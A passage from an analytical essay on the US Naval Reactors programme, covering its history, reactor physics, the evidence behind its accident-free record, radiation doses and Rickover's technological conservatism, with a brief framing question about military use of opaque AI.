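# The US Naval Reactors safety record, its technological conservatism, and military use of opaque AI

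## Naval Reactors and how a ship's reactor works

Naval Reactors is the US government office responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants, from initial research to disposal of the used reactor compartments. It runs the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, a joint program of the Department of Energy and the Department of the Navy under a single director. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineering officer, founded the office in 1948 and led it until 1982. Its plants now power every US submarine and aircraft carrier, and the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reports that they have run for more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident.

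### Founding and legal basis

The office has two parent organisations because of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, sole responsibility for developing atomic energy, so the Navy could not build a reactor on its own. Rickover was then a captain in the Bureau of Ships, which designed the Navy's vessels. He went with several officers and civilians to the Commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology, and came back to argue for a naval programme.

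Much of the Navy had other priorities. A wartime submariner who worked informally with the Oak Ridge group writes in the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) that in 1947 the Navy feared the Air Force would take over all nuclear weapons and was putting most of its research into arming aircraft carriers with them. Rickover went over the heads of some of his superiors and obtained a supporting directive from Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Chief of Naval Operations. On 4 August 1948 the Navy created a Nuclear Power Branch under Rickover within the Bureau of Ships. By 1949, under an agreement with the Commission, he directed the work for both the Commission and the Navy.

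In 1949 Rickover's office contracted with Westinghouse to develop a reactor cooled by pressurized water, and in 1950 with General Electric to explore one cooled by liquid metal. USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, got under way with the water-cooled plant on 17 January 1955, less than seven years after the branch opened. USS *Seawolf* followed in 1957 with a reactor cooled by liquid metal, but the Navy used water-cooled reactors in every later class.

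Rickover's standing depended on Congress more than on the Navy. In 1953 the Navy's engineers tried to end his career by not promoting him to admiral. The Senate held up the entire promotion list until the Secretary of the Navy convened a special board, which promoted him. In *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Williams (2026) calls Rickover "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry", even though Williams admires him and heads the agency that now houses the Energy Department's half of the programme.

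The arrangement had depended heavily on Rickover, who retired in 1982. On 1 February that year, President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, with the stated purpose of "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the programme (Reagan Library, 1982). Under the order, one person heads both the Energy Department and Navy halves for an eight-year term, which the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy can shorten or extend only if both agree. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion.

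The director's duties under the order cover the whole life of a plant: research, design, procurement, construction, testing, operating procedures, maintenance, refuelling and disposal. The director sets and enforces the standards for reactor safety and radiation, and oversees training. The Navy needs the director's agreement to choose, qualify and assign the people who operate the reactors. Within the Navy, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations.

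Two statutes now support the order. In 1984 Congress provided that it "shall remain in force until changed by law", which on a plain reading means that a president cannot withdraw it by signing another order. That sentence was long 50 U.S.C. 2511, the citation the programme's publications still use. Congress repealed the section on 18 December 2025 and re-enacted the sentence as 10 U.S.C. 6102, according to *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, the legal publisher Counsel Stack's copy of the new section. The other statute, 50 U.S.C. 2406, makes the director a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons. The director also has direct access to the Secretary of Energy.

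### Present size

The nuclear fleet had 69 submarines and 12 carriers at the end of 2025, plus three moored training ships, according to the programme's yearly report on radiation doses, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026). The training ships are at a pier in Charleston, South Carolina, where students learn to run a working reactor. The latest reactor count, from the end of 2024, is 97. Reactors outnumber ships because each carrier has two.

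These counts are approximate. The programme's 2025 booklet yields 66, 67 or 68 submarines for the end of 2024, depending on the page, perhaps because some tallies include boats before they are commissioned.

Two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, work solely on naval propulsion and have nearly 8,000 staff between them. Six shipyards with about 70,000 employees build, overhaul and refuel the fleet's ships. The headquarters, which the programme describes as small, directs all this work and makes every major technical decision itself.

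### From fission to the propeller

Every reactor in the fleet is a pressurized-water reactor. In its core, uranium atoms split and give off heat. Pumps push water past the hot fuel and around a closed, welded loop called the primary system, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. In the steam generators, heat from the primary water crosses a watertight boundary into a separate body of water, which is at lower pressure and boils. The steam spins the main turbines, which turn the propeller, and turbine generators, which make the ship's electricity. The steam then condenses, and feed pumps return the water to the steam generators.

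Primary water carries tiny amounts of corroded and worn metal, some of which settles on the core, where neutrons make it radioactive. In the steam generator, a boundary between the two loops keeps this material out of the turbines and the spaces where people work. No step in the cycle needs air, so food is the main limit on how long a nuclear submarine can stay submerged.

Water also helps control the reactor. Fission releases fast neutrons, and collisions with the water slow them down, which makes them far more likely to split uranium. If the core grows too hot, the water expands, fewer neutrons slow down, and power falls without the operators doing anything. The same effect matches the reactor's power to the ship's demand. When the crew opens the throttle, the turbines draw more steam, the primary water returns to the core cooler and denser, and power rises. This is why the programme calls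 its reactors "inherently stable" and says they can handle operating changes without immediate action by the crew.

### Why a core can melt after shutdown

Operators stop a reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction almost at once. The reactor still produces heat, because fission leaves behind radioactive fragments that release energy as they decay, at a rate operators cannot change. According to *Decay Heat*, a page from a Department of Energy training handbook, this heat starts at roughly 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power, and may fall to about 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day. A reactor that had been running at 1,000 megawatts would still produce around 10 megawatts a day after shutdown. The figures depend on how long the reactor had run and at what power.

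Water must keep carrying that heat away. Otherwise the core heats up until the fuel melts, as the companion page *Calculation of Decay Heat* explains. Melting breaks the seal around the fuel and releases radioactive fragments into the primary water, and any leak in the primary system can then carry them further.

This happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, in a civilian pressurized-water reactor. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, gives the sequence in *Three Mile Island Accident*. A fairly minor fault in the secondary circuit made the primary water heat up, and the reactor shut itself down in about a second, as designed. A relief valve then failed to close. The instruments did not show the operators that it was open, and so much primary water drained away that nothing removed the decay heat. Part of the core melted, though no single fault would have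 been enough to damage it. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, calls it the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, though the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on health.

### How a ship's reactor differs from a power station's

Naval plants work on the same principle but are much smaller. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island could supply 959 megawatts of electricity. The Navy does not publish the power of its reactors, but a ship needs far less. A smaller core leaves less decay heat to remove, which makes the worst accident easier to prevent.

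US naval reactors also use different fuel. Their uranium is enriched to more than 90 percent in the isotope that splits most readily, against 3 to 5 percent in most power stations. The fuel therefore holds enough energy for a small core to last for decades. The Navy designed the reactor of a Virginia-class attack submarine to run for the ship's planned 33 years without refuelling, whereas a power station takes on new fuel every year or two. The programme states that its fuel elements can withstand heavy shock and fully contain their fission products.

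A power station usually runs at a steady output for months, while a warship changes speed often and abruptly, must keep its machinery quiet, and has to keep working after a nearby explosion. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* attributes the stricter standards for naval components, compared with civilian ones, to these demands and to the crew's closeness to the reactor. Making the heavy components takes four to eight years of machining, welding, heat treatment and testing.

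The crew eats and sleeps a short walk from the core. A primary shield surrounds the reactor vessel, and a secondary shield surrounds the compartment that holds most of the reactor piping. Nobody may enter that compartment until the reactor has shut down. Mueller and colleagues report that in 2025 the average nuclear-trained sailor aboard ship received less than 3 percent as much radiation from the plant as the average American gets from natural background sources. The crew also relies on the reactor for air, fresh water, heat and movement, and has no scientists or design engineers aboard to consult. An operator ashore who has doubts about a reactor can shut it down and let the grid make up the lost power, but a submarine under the Arctic ice has no grid to draw on.

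The naval setting makes some things easier and others harder, so a comparison of the Navy's record with that of civilian plants has to allow for both.

### Two theories of accidents

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous, complex systems for long periods with far fewer serious failures than the hazards would suggest. They looked at air traffic control, a large electric utility and flight operations on Navy aircraft carriers. On the carriers they found constant training, several people checking the same thing, and a rule that even the most junior sailor on deck must stop flight operations on seeing a danger. They concluded that people can make work safer by the way they organize it. But researchers call an organization highly reliable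 because of its good results, so the label cannot explain those results. Applying it to Naval Reactors only restates the program's record, and any explanation has to come from particular habits and rules.

The sociologist Charles Perrow took the opposite view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which opens with Three Mile Island. He sorted technologies by their complexity and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see as they happen. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene before a fault spreads. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, however careful the staff. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because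 they happen often. He thought extra safety devices offer only limited help, since each adds parts that can interact. He also thought managers face a dilemma, because tight coupling calls for strict central control while complexity calls for operators who are free to improvise, and one organization can hardly provide both.

Perrow counted nuclear power among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, but a long accident-free record in naval reactors may not be evidence against his theory. The programme describes its plants as small, fairly uncomplicated and able to absorb disturbances without quick action by the crew. If that is accurate, they are simpler and more loosely coupled than the power stations he had in mind, and his theory would predict fewer accidents in them regardless of how well the programme is run.

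### What carries the record?

The programme's 2025 booklet explains the safety record in two ways. One passage credits strong central technical leadership, thorough training, conservatism in design and operation, and a norm of excellence. Another credits personal responsibility, technical knowledge, rigorous training and auditing. Williams traces the record to Rickover's perfectionism. Most of these factors fall under three properties. Technological conservatism is the rule that a new design goes to sea only after engineers understand it, have tested it at full scale and have given it wide margins. Technical ownership means that the office answerable for a system also has the knowledge and authority to decide how to design, build and run it. The third property is rigorous training and examination of everyone who operates a plant. Nobody in the programme ranks the three, and because it has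 always had all of them, it is hard to tell which one accounts for the record.

The ranking matters for applying the Navy's example to military use of opaque AI, meaning systems that learn their behaviour from data and that even their makers cannot fully explain from the design. If the safety record depends mainly on conservatism, a military that fields such systems on a shortened schedule gives up the main cause of that record. If ownership or training matters more, a fast adopter might keep some of the benefit, provided that people can take ownership of, and train for, a system that nobody fully understands. If small, stable water-cooled reactors explain most of the record, it offers little guidance on AI.

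## What "no reactor accident" counts and what it proves

The programme has worded its central safety claim in several ways, which differ in what would count against them. In a summary sent to the chairman of the NRC, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2017) said that it had never had a "nuclear accident" and had released no radioactivity harmful to people or marine life. In its 2025 booklet, the programme says it has never had a "reactor accident", or a release with an adverse effect on human health or the quality of the environment. "Nuclear accident" is the wider term, since it could include a mishap with spent fuel on a train. The 2025 wording on releases is wider, because the environment includes more than marine life. Neither sentence defines "accident", but the natural reading is damage to a reactor core, or a release that harms people or the environment.

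The programme's yearly reports of May 2026 make narrower claims. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, conclude that the ships' radioactivity has had no discernible effect on the environment, but they do not claim that there has never been a reactor accident. Two companion reports on radiation doses use the threshold at which the Department of Energy must appoint an Accident Investigation Board, which is an event that exposes one person to 10 rem or more of external radiation (the rem is a unit of dose, and the federal limit for a nuclear worker is 5 a year). In one, Mueller and colleagues report that no such event has ever happened on the ships or in the shipyards. In the other, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities*, Mueller, Caskey and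 Tyson (2026) report the same for the land sites. This is the only version of the claim with a threshold, but it measures harm to a person, and a core could melt inside a sealed plant without giving anyone 10 rem.

The record also covers only the reactors that Naval Reactors controls. In January 1961 an explosion in SL-1, a small reactor in Idaho, killed its three operators. The Army ran that reactor, so the accident does not appear in the Navy's count.

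The programme's count of reactor-years appears to include time in port and in overhaul, when a ship's reactor is often shut down. In 2017 the programme reported 101 reactors, which matches the sum of one in each of 75 submarines, two in each of 11 carriers, and one in each of two moored training ships and two prototypes (full-scale plants on land). Between the 2017 summary and the end of 2024, the total rose from over 6,900 reactor-years to over 7,600, which is close to a full year for every reactor in every calendar year. The programme's total of 177 million miles comes to about 23,000 miles per reactor-year, which a ship covers in about 65 days at 15 knots, or 190 days at a slow 5 knots. A civilian reactor runs near full power for most of the year.

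### Thresher and Scorpion

Two US submarines have sunk with their reactors aboard. USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving trial 200 miles off the coast of Maine on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a seawater pipe in the engine room had probably failed. In the court's account, spray from the leak disabled electrical equipment and the reactor shut down, leaving the boat without main propulsion when it needed power to climb. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but the air stopped flowing early, probably because moisture in it froze in the lines. A Navy acoustics analyst later argued from sound recordings that an electrical fault came first and that the sea entered only when the hull collapsed.

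In both accounts, the reactor's shutdown was one of the events that led to the loss. The shutdown protected the core, as designed. But according to later accounts by submarine officers, the operating rules of the time then required the crew to cut off steam to the turbines and go through a restart that took several minutes. After the loss, Naval Reactors introduced a faster restart and let crews keep drawing steam from the heat left in the plant.

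Rickover told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the loss of the USS Thresher was due to the way the Navy designed, built and inspected its ships, not to one bad joint or component. This placed the fault mostly outside his own office. The Navy's main remedy, the SUBSAFE programme, likewise dealt with the hull and the seawater systems. The new reactor restart procedure suggests that the reactor's operating rules also mattered.

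USS *Scorpion* sank on 22 May 1968 southwest of the Azores, with 99 men aboard. The Navy never established the cause with certainty, and no public evidence points to the reactor.

Neither loss counts as a reactor accident on the programme's terms, and the physical evidence supports that. Mueller and colleagues explain that seawater flooding a reactor helps to cool it, which makes the fuel less likely to melt. Survey teams sampled both wrecks several times up to 1998 and found no sign of a release from the fuel. They did find cobalt-60, a radioactive product of corroded metal, which had escaped from both coolant systems into the sediment. The highest reading in 1998 was less than a tenth of the natural radioactivity in the same mud. Both wrecks therefore released radioactivity, and the "no reactor accident" claim holds because nobody has measured any harm from it. The last survey in the Navy's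 list is now 28 years old, though the fuel's cladding corrodes by only a few millionths of an inch a year.

*Thresher* also shows a limit of the "no reactor accident" record. The programme counts harm from a reactor overheating or leaking, but not harm that follows when a reactor shuts down while the ship needs it. A plant that shut down at the slightest doubt would have an excellent reactor record but would endanger its crew.

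### Leaks, spills and the readings at Sasebo

The Navy's nuclear ships and their bases release small amounts of radioactivity every year. According to Mueller and colleagues, their combined releases of long-lived gamma emitters within 12 miles of shore have been less than 0.002 curie (a unit of radioactivity) a year since 1971. Farther out, the total has been at most 0.4 curie a year since 1973, about what a cube of seawater 100 yards on a side contains naturally. These totals exclude tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. The fleet releases up to 200 curies of tritium a year, almost all in the open ocean, and the Navy reports it separately because far more occurs naturally.

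Unplanned leaks fall under the same rule. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the attack submarine USS *Houston* had been leaking slightly radioactive water through a valve, unnoticed, for about two years, including during visits to Japanese ports. The Navy put the total radioactivity released at less than half a millionth of a curie, which is too little to harm anyone.

The best-known dispute dates from May 1968, when monitors in the Japanese port of Sasebo recorded radiation reported at 10 to 20 times the usual level while the attack submarine USS *Swordfish* was there. Japanese scientists suspected a discharge of reactor coolant, and US officials denied that the submarine was the source. Port visits stopped for some months, until Washington gave assurances about discharging coolant in Japanese harbours. Later sampling could hardly have settled the matter, because most of the radioactivity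 in fresh coolant is short-lived. Mueller and colleagues calculate that even the longest-lived of these substances falls to a thousandth of its initial concentration in about a day. If the coolant did come from *Swordfish*, the event would still not count as a reactor accident under either of the programme's wordings, unless someone showed that it did harm.

One case from the land sites fits the wording badly. In 1955 a radioactive particle lodged in a worker's ear canal for about nine days. He lost 65 percent of the hearing in that ear and won compensation in 1959, Mueller and colleagues report. The dose to the eardrum was very high but local, and they do not count the case under the 10-rem test. The case does not contradict the 2025 sentence if "release" means an escape into the surroundings, but on a looser reading it is a release of radioactivity that injured someone.

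### Radiation doses and injury claims

Radiation doses are the best-documented part of the record. Mueller and colleagues report a combined dose of 340 rem in 2025 for everyone the programme monitored on ships and at bases and shipyards. That is about 2 percent of the total in the peak year, 1966, although the fleet now has more ships. The average dose per person was 0.006 rem in the fleet and 0.009 rem in the shipyards, and nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

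"No adverse effect" can only mean no detectable effect. The programme assumes that any dose may carry some risk, and it uses a standard estimate that a dose of 1 rem to each of 10,000 workers would cause about four extra cancer deaths. Workers received a total of roughly 17,000 to 20,000 rem in 1966, which at that rate implies seven or eight eventual deaths from one year's work. The 2025 total implies about 0.14. The estimate is extrapolated from much higher doses, and the National Academy of Sciences allows that the true number may be zero. No study could pick out so few deaths in a country where about one person in five dies of cancer. All but one of the studies that the Navy took part in found no link between dose and cancer deaths. The exception found a slight rise in leukaemia with dose in a limited group of workers.

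The number of injuries attributed to the programme depends on who judges the claims. Mueller and colleagues list 1,902 claims over the programme's history, 73 of them successful, and the Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified. Since 2023 the list has left out new claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which awarded 128 in 2025 alone. The Navy's objection has some merit. Most of those claimants had lifetime doses under 1 rem, the highest dose was 6 rem, and the VA may weigh other considerations besides whether radiation probably caused the illness. But the total of 73 is far below the number of veterans the government has compensated. In 2020 the programme also found that its VA data were incomplete and added 73 claims, 43 of them successful.

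### Who checks the record

Most of the checking is internal. Naval Reactors posts its own auditors full-time at each shipyard, headquarters staff do further inspections, and radiation technicians must stop any work that could lead to a violation. The NRC received the 2017 summary but does not license naval reactors.

Several outside bodies have looked at parts of the record:

- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has surveyed harbours that nuclear ships use, and its findings agreed with the Navy's. Its most recent reports date from 2005.
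- States also take samples, and Washington State published a joint report with a naval shipyard covering July 2024 to July 2025.
- The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health examined radiation controls at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in 1983 and judged unreported accidents extremely unlikely.
- The General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, spent 14 months on the programme's Energy Department sites. It concluded in 1991 that the laboratories measured and reported doses accurately.

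These findings come from bodies with no stake in the programme, although the Navy chose which conclusions to reprint. Most are old, and they concern doses and contamination. In 2025 the Navy itself took 1,306 samples of harbour sediment and detected no cobalt-60 in any of them. These results are good evidence that ships are not leaking in port, but such sampling would not reveal a reactor that came close to damage at sea without leaking.

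*Naval Accidents 1945–1988*, published by William Arkin and Joshua Handler in 1989, lists more than 1,200 accidents in the world's navies. It is one of the Neptune Papers, a series critical of nuclear weapons at sea. Most of the accidents were collisions, fires, groundings and similar events that had nothing to do with a reactor, so the list does not refute the programme's claim to have had no reactor accident. It does show how much can go wrong on nuclear-powered ships without counting as a reactor accident.

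Because the Navy does not publish its core designs, reactor operating logs or equipment failure reports, neither side can learn from public sources how often a reactor has shut down unexpectedly or how close any plant has come to losing its cooling. Much of the *Thresher* inquiry stayed classified for more than half a century, until a retired submarine officer sued and a federal court ordered the Navy in 2020 to begin releasing it.

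A melted core would be much harder to hide than a near miss. Repairing or scrapping the plant would involve hundreds of shipyard workers, and low-level waste from the shipyards goes to commercial burial sites licensed by the NRC or a state. The programme has also trained more than 158,000 operators, many of whom now work in civilian plants. So it is reasonable to accept that no US naval core has melted. Outsiders mostly have to take the Navy's word on whether any core has suffered slight fuel damage.

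### What 7,600 clean reactor-years can prove

If the claim is true, it puts a limit on how dangerous the reactors can be. Suppose that every reactor has the same small chance *r* of an accident in each year, and that accidents happen independently of one another. The chance of getting through *T* reactor-years with none is then very nearly e^(−*rT*). To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5 percent:

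e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *rT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*T*

When no accidents have occurred in *T* reactor-years, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the accident rate at about 3/*T*. With *T* = 7,600, the limit is about one accident in 2,500 reactor-years, or one every 26 years for a fleet of 97 reactors.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Any higher rate would have left less than a 5 percent chance of a clean record. A rate of one in 500 would have left less than one chance in a million, so the record rules out a really dangerous plant. But a rate of one in 11,000 would have made a clean record as likely as not, so the record cannot confirm the very low rates that engineers aim for. The NRC's benchmark for core damage at civilian plants is one in 10,000 reactor-years. The Navy would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to show by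 experience alone that its reactors meet this benchmark. That would take another 230 years at the present fleet size.

The limit is less certain than it looks because its assumptions may not hold. Accidents may not be independent, because dozens of submarines share a design and a hidden flaw in one could be in all of them. The calculation also counts time in port the same as time at full power. If only half the reactor-years carried real risk, the limit would rise to one in about 1,270. The accident rate may also have changed. The accident-free years of the 1960s and 1970s are evidence about Rickover's organization, and they apply to today's organization only to the extent that it still works the same way. The last 20 years alone, at roughly 100 reactors, give about 2,000 reactor-years and a limit of one in 670.

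### The comparison with civilian reactors

The Navy's record can be compared with that of US civilian power reactors, which have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. One accident in that time, Three Mile Island, destroyed a large part of a core. Some lists also include Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan where a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in 1966 and some fuel melted.

If Three Mile Island is the only accident counted, the civilian rate is one per 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate the Navy would be expected to have had about 1.5 accidents in 7,600 reactor-years, and the chance of having none is e^(−1.52), or 22 percent. Counting Fermi 1 as well doubles the expected number and lowers the chance to about 5 percent. The 5,000 is a round figure, but raising or lowering it by a tenth still leaves the first chance between 18 and 25 percent and the second between 3 and 6 percent.

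These calculations are still too favorable to the Navy because they treat the civilian accident rate as known, when it is estimated from only one or two accidents. A fairer test assumes that both groups of reactors are equally safe, so each accident was equally likely to happen at any point in the combined 12,600 reactor-years, of which 5,000 are civilian. Under that assumption, the chance that a single accident would be civilian is 40 percent, and the chance that two would both be civilian is 16 percent. The chance would fall below 5 percent only if there had been at least four accidents, all of them civilian. On accident counts alone, the Navy's record is better than the civilian one, but luck could plausibly explain the difference.

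A sample this small could easily miss a real difference in safety between the two, even a large one, so it does not show that they are equally safe. A clear difference would not establish the cause either, since naval reactors are smaller, run at lower average power and use sturdier fuel. The accidents aboard Soviet submarines show that ship reactors can fail badly, so the type alone does not guarantee safety.

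Analysts could learn much more from minor failures than from the absence of accidents. Failed pumps, unplanned shutdowns and operators' mistakes are common enough to count, and engineers can estimate how often such faults would combine into core damage. The NRC does this for civilian plants using largely public reports. The Navy's equivalent reports are not public, and some would be hard to use even if they were. Mueller and colleagues say that the programme has repeatedly widened its definition of a "radiological incident" to include smaller and smaller faults, so that staff keep finding things to correct. That may be good for safety, but it also means analysts cannot use the yearly number of incidents to judge whether the work is getting safer.

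## Technological conservatism: what Naval Reactors refuses and what it adopts

On 24 May 1979, eight weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, Rickover explained to a House subcommittee how he designed reactors. In his prepared text, *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), he defended conservatism as a way to "allow for possible unknown and unforeseen effects". For example, an engineer who suspects that some of the loads on a pipe are still unknown makes it thicker than the known loads require.

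Technological conservatism extends that idea to the whole plant. Engineers must understand a design, test it at full scale and give it wide margins before it goes to sea, but the rule does not limit what they may try ashore.

Technological conservatism is different from refusing novelty. An office can reject every new idea and still send out a familiar plant that it does not fully understand, or it can adopt an unfamiliar metal and study it until it understands it. Slow development is not evidence of conservatism either, because a design can spend ten years on paper without a single test. Cautious operation is also separate, because it depends on the crew, who may cut power at the first odd reading whether the plant has wide margins or none. Such caution can even do harm, as the loss of *Thresher* suggested.

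### The design principles

Rickover listed fourteen practices in 1979, and Duncan reprints a shorter list that Rickover gave Congress in 1982. The later list begins with "Avoid committing ships and crews to highly developmental and untried systems and concepts." This rule restricted committing ships and crews to untried systems, but Naval Reactors still developed many such systems in its laboratories.

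Rickover's engineers built in margins by designing plants for the worst credible conditions rather than average or probable ones. For example, a pump might have to work with warm seawater, a worn bearing and a failed neighbouring pump. A statistical designer would estimate how often the three coincide, while Rickover's engineers would assume that they will. The resulting pump is heavier and more expensive, but it still works if the three coincide more often than expected.

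Rickover thought engineers had to build in this margin from the first sketch. If the basic design has too little, they can only make up for it by adding equipment, which makes the plant more complicated and less reliable. Perrow made much the same argument about safety devices five years later.

The two lists also call for redundancy, so that the failure of one part neither damages the reactor nor stops the ship. They call for a plant stable enough to get through expected disturbances without immediate action by the crew, and for systems simple enough that operators can control them directly, with little automation. The stability makes direct control practical, because the water-cooled core steadies itself in the first seconds and gives the operators time to think.

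Materials had to have a record of use in the same kind of service. Suppliers ran critical components through accelerated life tests, which simulate years of wear in less time. Specially trained inspectors checked equipment at many points during manufacture and signed for each completed step. Engineers then confirmed the design with calculations, full-scale mock-ups and a complete working plant on land.

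Naval Reactors aimed to prevent accidents rather than rely heavily on equipment for coping with them. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the government's reactor testing station, contrasts this with the Atomic Energy Commission's approach, which was to put test reactors in a remote place and add safeguards to limit the consequences of an accident. Distance cannot protect a submarine crew, who live near the reactor and have no way to escape.

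Rickover warned the subcommittee against copying just one item from his list. An admiral whose conventional ships had serious engineering trouble had once asked him for a copy of a single procedure, hoping it would solve the problem, but it did not. Rickover had an interest in presenting the parts of his programme as inseparable, but his warning is one reason to doubt that design rules alone explain the record.

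### Water against sodium

Sodium cooling is the clearest case of Naval Reactors rejecting a technology, and the programme built it before rejecting it. In the late 1940s Naval Reactors studied pressurized water, liquid metal and gas as ways to carry heat out of a reactor core. It dropped gas in 1949, according to the Naval Submarine League. Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* describes the two remaining lines of work as insurance, since the Navy would still have a reactor if one of them failed. Sodium was the back-up. Rickover's team preferred water, partly because engineers already had well-developed codes for pressure vessels from steam and chemical plants, according to Atomic Insights' *Pressurized Water*.

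Sodium stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, so a sodium-cooled plant could make hotter steam, turn more of its heat into work and do without heavy pressure vessels. Davis (2017), in *Seawolf Tries Sodium*, adds that the sodium plant's electromagnetic pumps had no moving parts and used a quarter of the power of the pumps in the water-cooled design. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. *SSN 575 (Seawolf)*, a history by the Naval Reactors Historical Association, a private group that supports former staff, notes that sodium also freezes at about 200 degrees Fahrenheit, so a shut-down plant needs constant heating. It adds that the reactor ran on faster neutrons than a water-cooled one. These split uranium less efficiently, which cancelled some of the gain from hotter steam.

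General Electric built a land prototype at West Milton, New York, while the Electric Boat shipyard in Connecticut built *Seawolf*. In June 1955 the prototype ran at full power for the equivalent of more than 2,000 miles. In July it developed leaks in its steam generators, where only metal walls separated the sodium system from the water. Electric Boat launched *Seawolf* that month and installed her reactor plant in December.

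The Seawolf's plant leaked during a full-power test at the dock in August 1956. Rickover told Congress that finding and repairing one small leak took three months of round-the-clock work. Workers plugged some of the heat exchanger tubes and disconnected the superheaters, which heat the steam further. The ship could then reach about 90 percent of her full speed.

Repairs were slow partly because of radiation. Davis quotes Rickover as saying that sodium became 30,000 times as radioactive as water in the reactor, and that its radioactivity took 14.7 hours to fall by half, against about 8 seconds for water. Sodium therefore needs about 15 half-lives, or nine days, to fall to the level at which water starts. A fault that a crew could reach soon after shutting down a water-cooled plant might stay out of reach for a week on a sodium-cooled ship.

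In November 1956, before *Seawolf* had been to sea, Rickover told the Atomic Energy Commission that he would replace her sodium-cooled reactor with a water-cooled one. She began her trials in January 1957 and ran for nearly two years on a plant that the Navy had already decided to remove, covering 71,611 miles, including a 60-day submerged voyage. Nobody entered the reactor compartment in that time. The conversion began in December 1958 and ended with her recommissioning in September 1960. It was possible because her designers had made the compartment much larger than the sodium plant needed, to keep the hull's diameter.

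The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program now says *Seawolf* operated successfully until her first refuelling. Her mileage supports that, but the leaks and lost power show why the Navy did not repeat the design. Rickover rejected sodium after running two plants, but he allowed that it might have advantages for power stations on land. He judged it "too dangerous for a ship", where the sodium would be near seawater and the crew could not wait nine days to make a repair. On a strict reading of his later rule, though, *Seawolf* should not have sailed with that plant.

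### Shielding and the cost of weight

The programme chose a wide margin for radiation shielding where a narrower one would have been legal, even though shielding is mostly dead weight, which submarine designers try hard to avoid. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974) describes how Rickover's staff tested shielding materials at the Oak Ridge research reactor and how Rickover judged the resulting design for *Nautilus* against civilian limits on radiation exposure. He accepted that even those limits might later prove too loose. Hewlett and Duncan were historians for the Atomic Energy Commission. Rickover had suggested the book and opened his files to them, but they finished the manuscript before he saw it.

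By 1979 Rickover had often come under pressure to thin the shielding of new ships. He told the subcommittee that removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would make it only 2 percent lighter but raise the crew's exposure tenfold. The average ship's operator received a tenth of a rem in 1978, so the thinner shield would have meant roughly 1 rem a year, a fifth of the federal limit. By the programme's own risk estimate, the extra dose would eventually cause three or four cancer deaths for every 10,000 operators exposed for a year.

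What the Navy gave up in speed can be estimated too. The power *P* needed to drive a submerged hull grows roughly with its surface area and with the cube of its speed *v*. Surface area grows with the two-thirds power of the displacement *D*, which is the weight of water that the submarine pushes aside. So

*P* ∝ *D*^(2/3) *v*³, and therefore *v* ∝ *P*^(1/3) *D*^(−2/9)

Making the whole submarine 2 percent smaller with the same engine would increase its speed by about 0.45 percent, or a tenth of a knot at 25 knots. Rickover picked an example that suited him, but in this case the calculation strongly supports his position.

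### Instruments and controls

The preference for direct control by operators shaped the control room. Rickover's 1979 list includes "minimum reliance" on automatic control, and the 1982 list repeats the point. An automatic system adds parts that can fail, and it can hide what the plant is doing from its operators. Neither list mentions digital equipment.

Rickover had no objection to computers as such. Hewlett and Duncan report that Robert Brodsky, a member of his staff, specialized in using high-speed digital computers for reactor physics and design, and that the Navy project soon became a centre for information on the computer codes. In the 1950s the programme used computers to calculate how a core would behave, but kept the control of running reactors as simple as it could. Tests on land can catch errors in design calculations, but an error in a control system may not appear until the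 reactor is at sea.

The Navy publishes little about the electronics in its reactor plants, so outsiders cannot easily date the move from analogue to digital instruments. Naval Reactors has become more open to some technologies. The 1982 list states that simulators are "not an acceptable training device" for naval operators. The programme's 2025 booklet describes an extensive range of simulators, including replicas of submarine engine rooms, though trainees must still qualify on a running reactor before they go to sea. The booklet also lists automation as a new concept in the Columbia class, the next generation of ballistic missile submarines, but does not specify how much of it involves the reactor.

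### Prototypes on land

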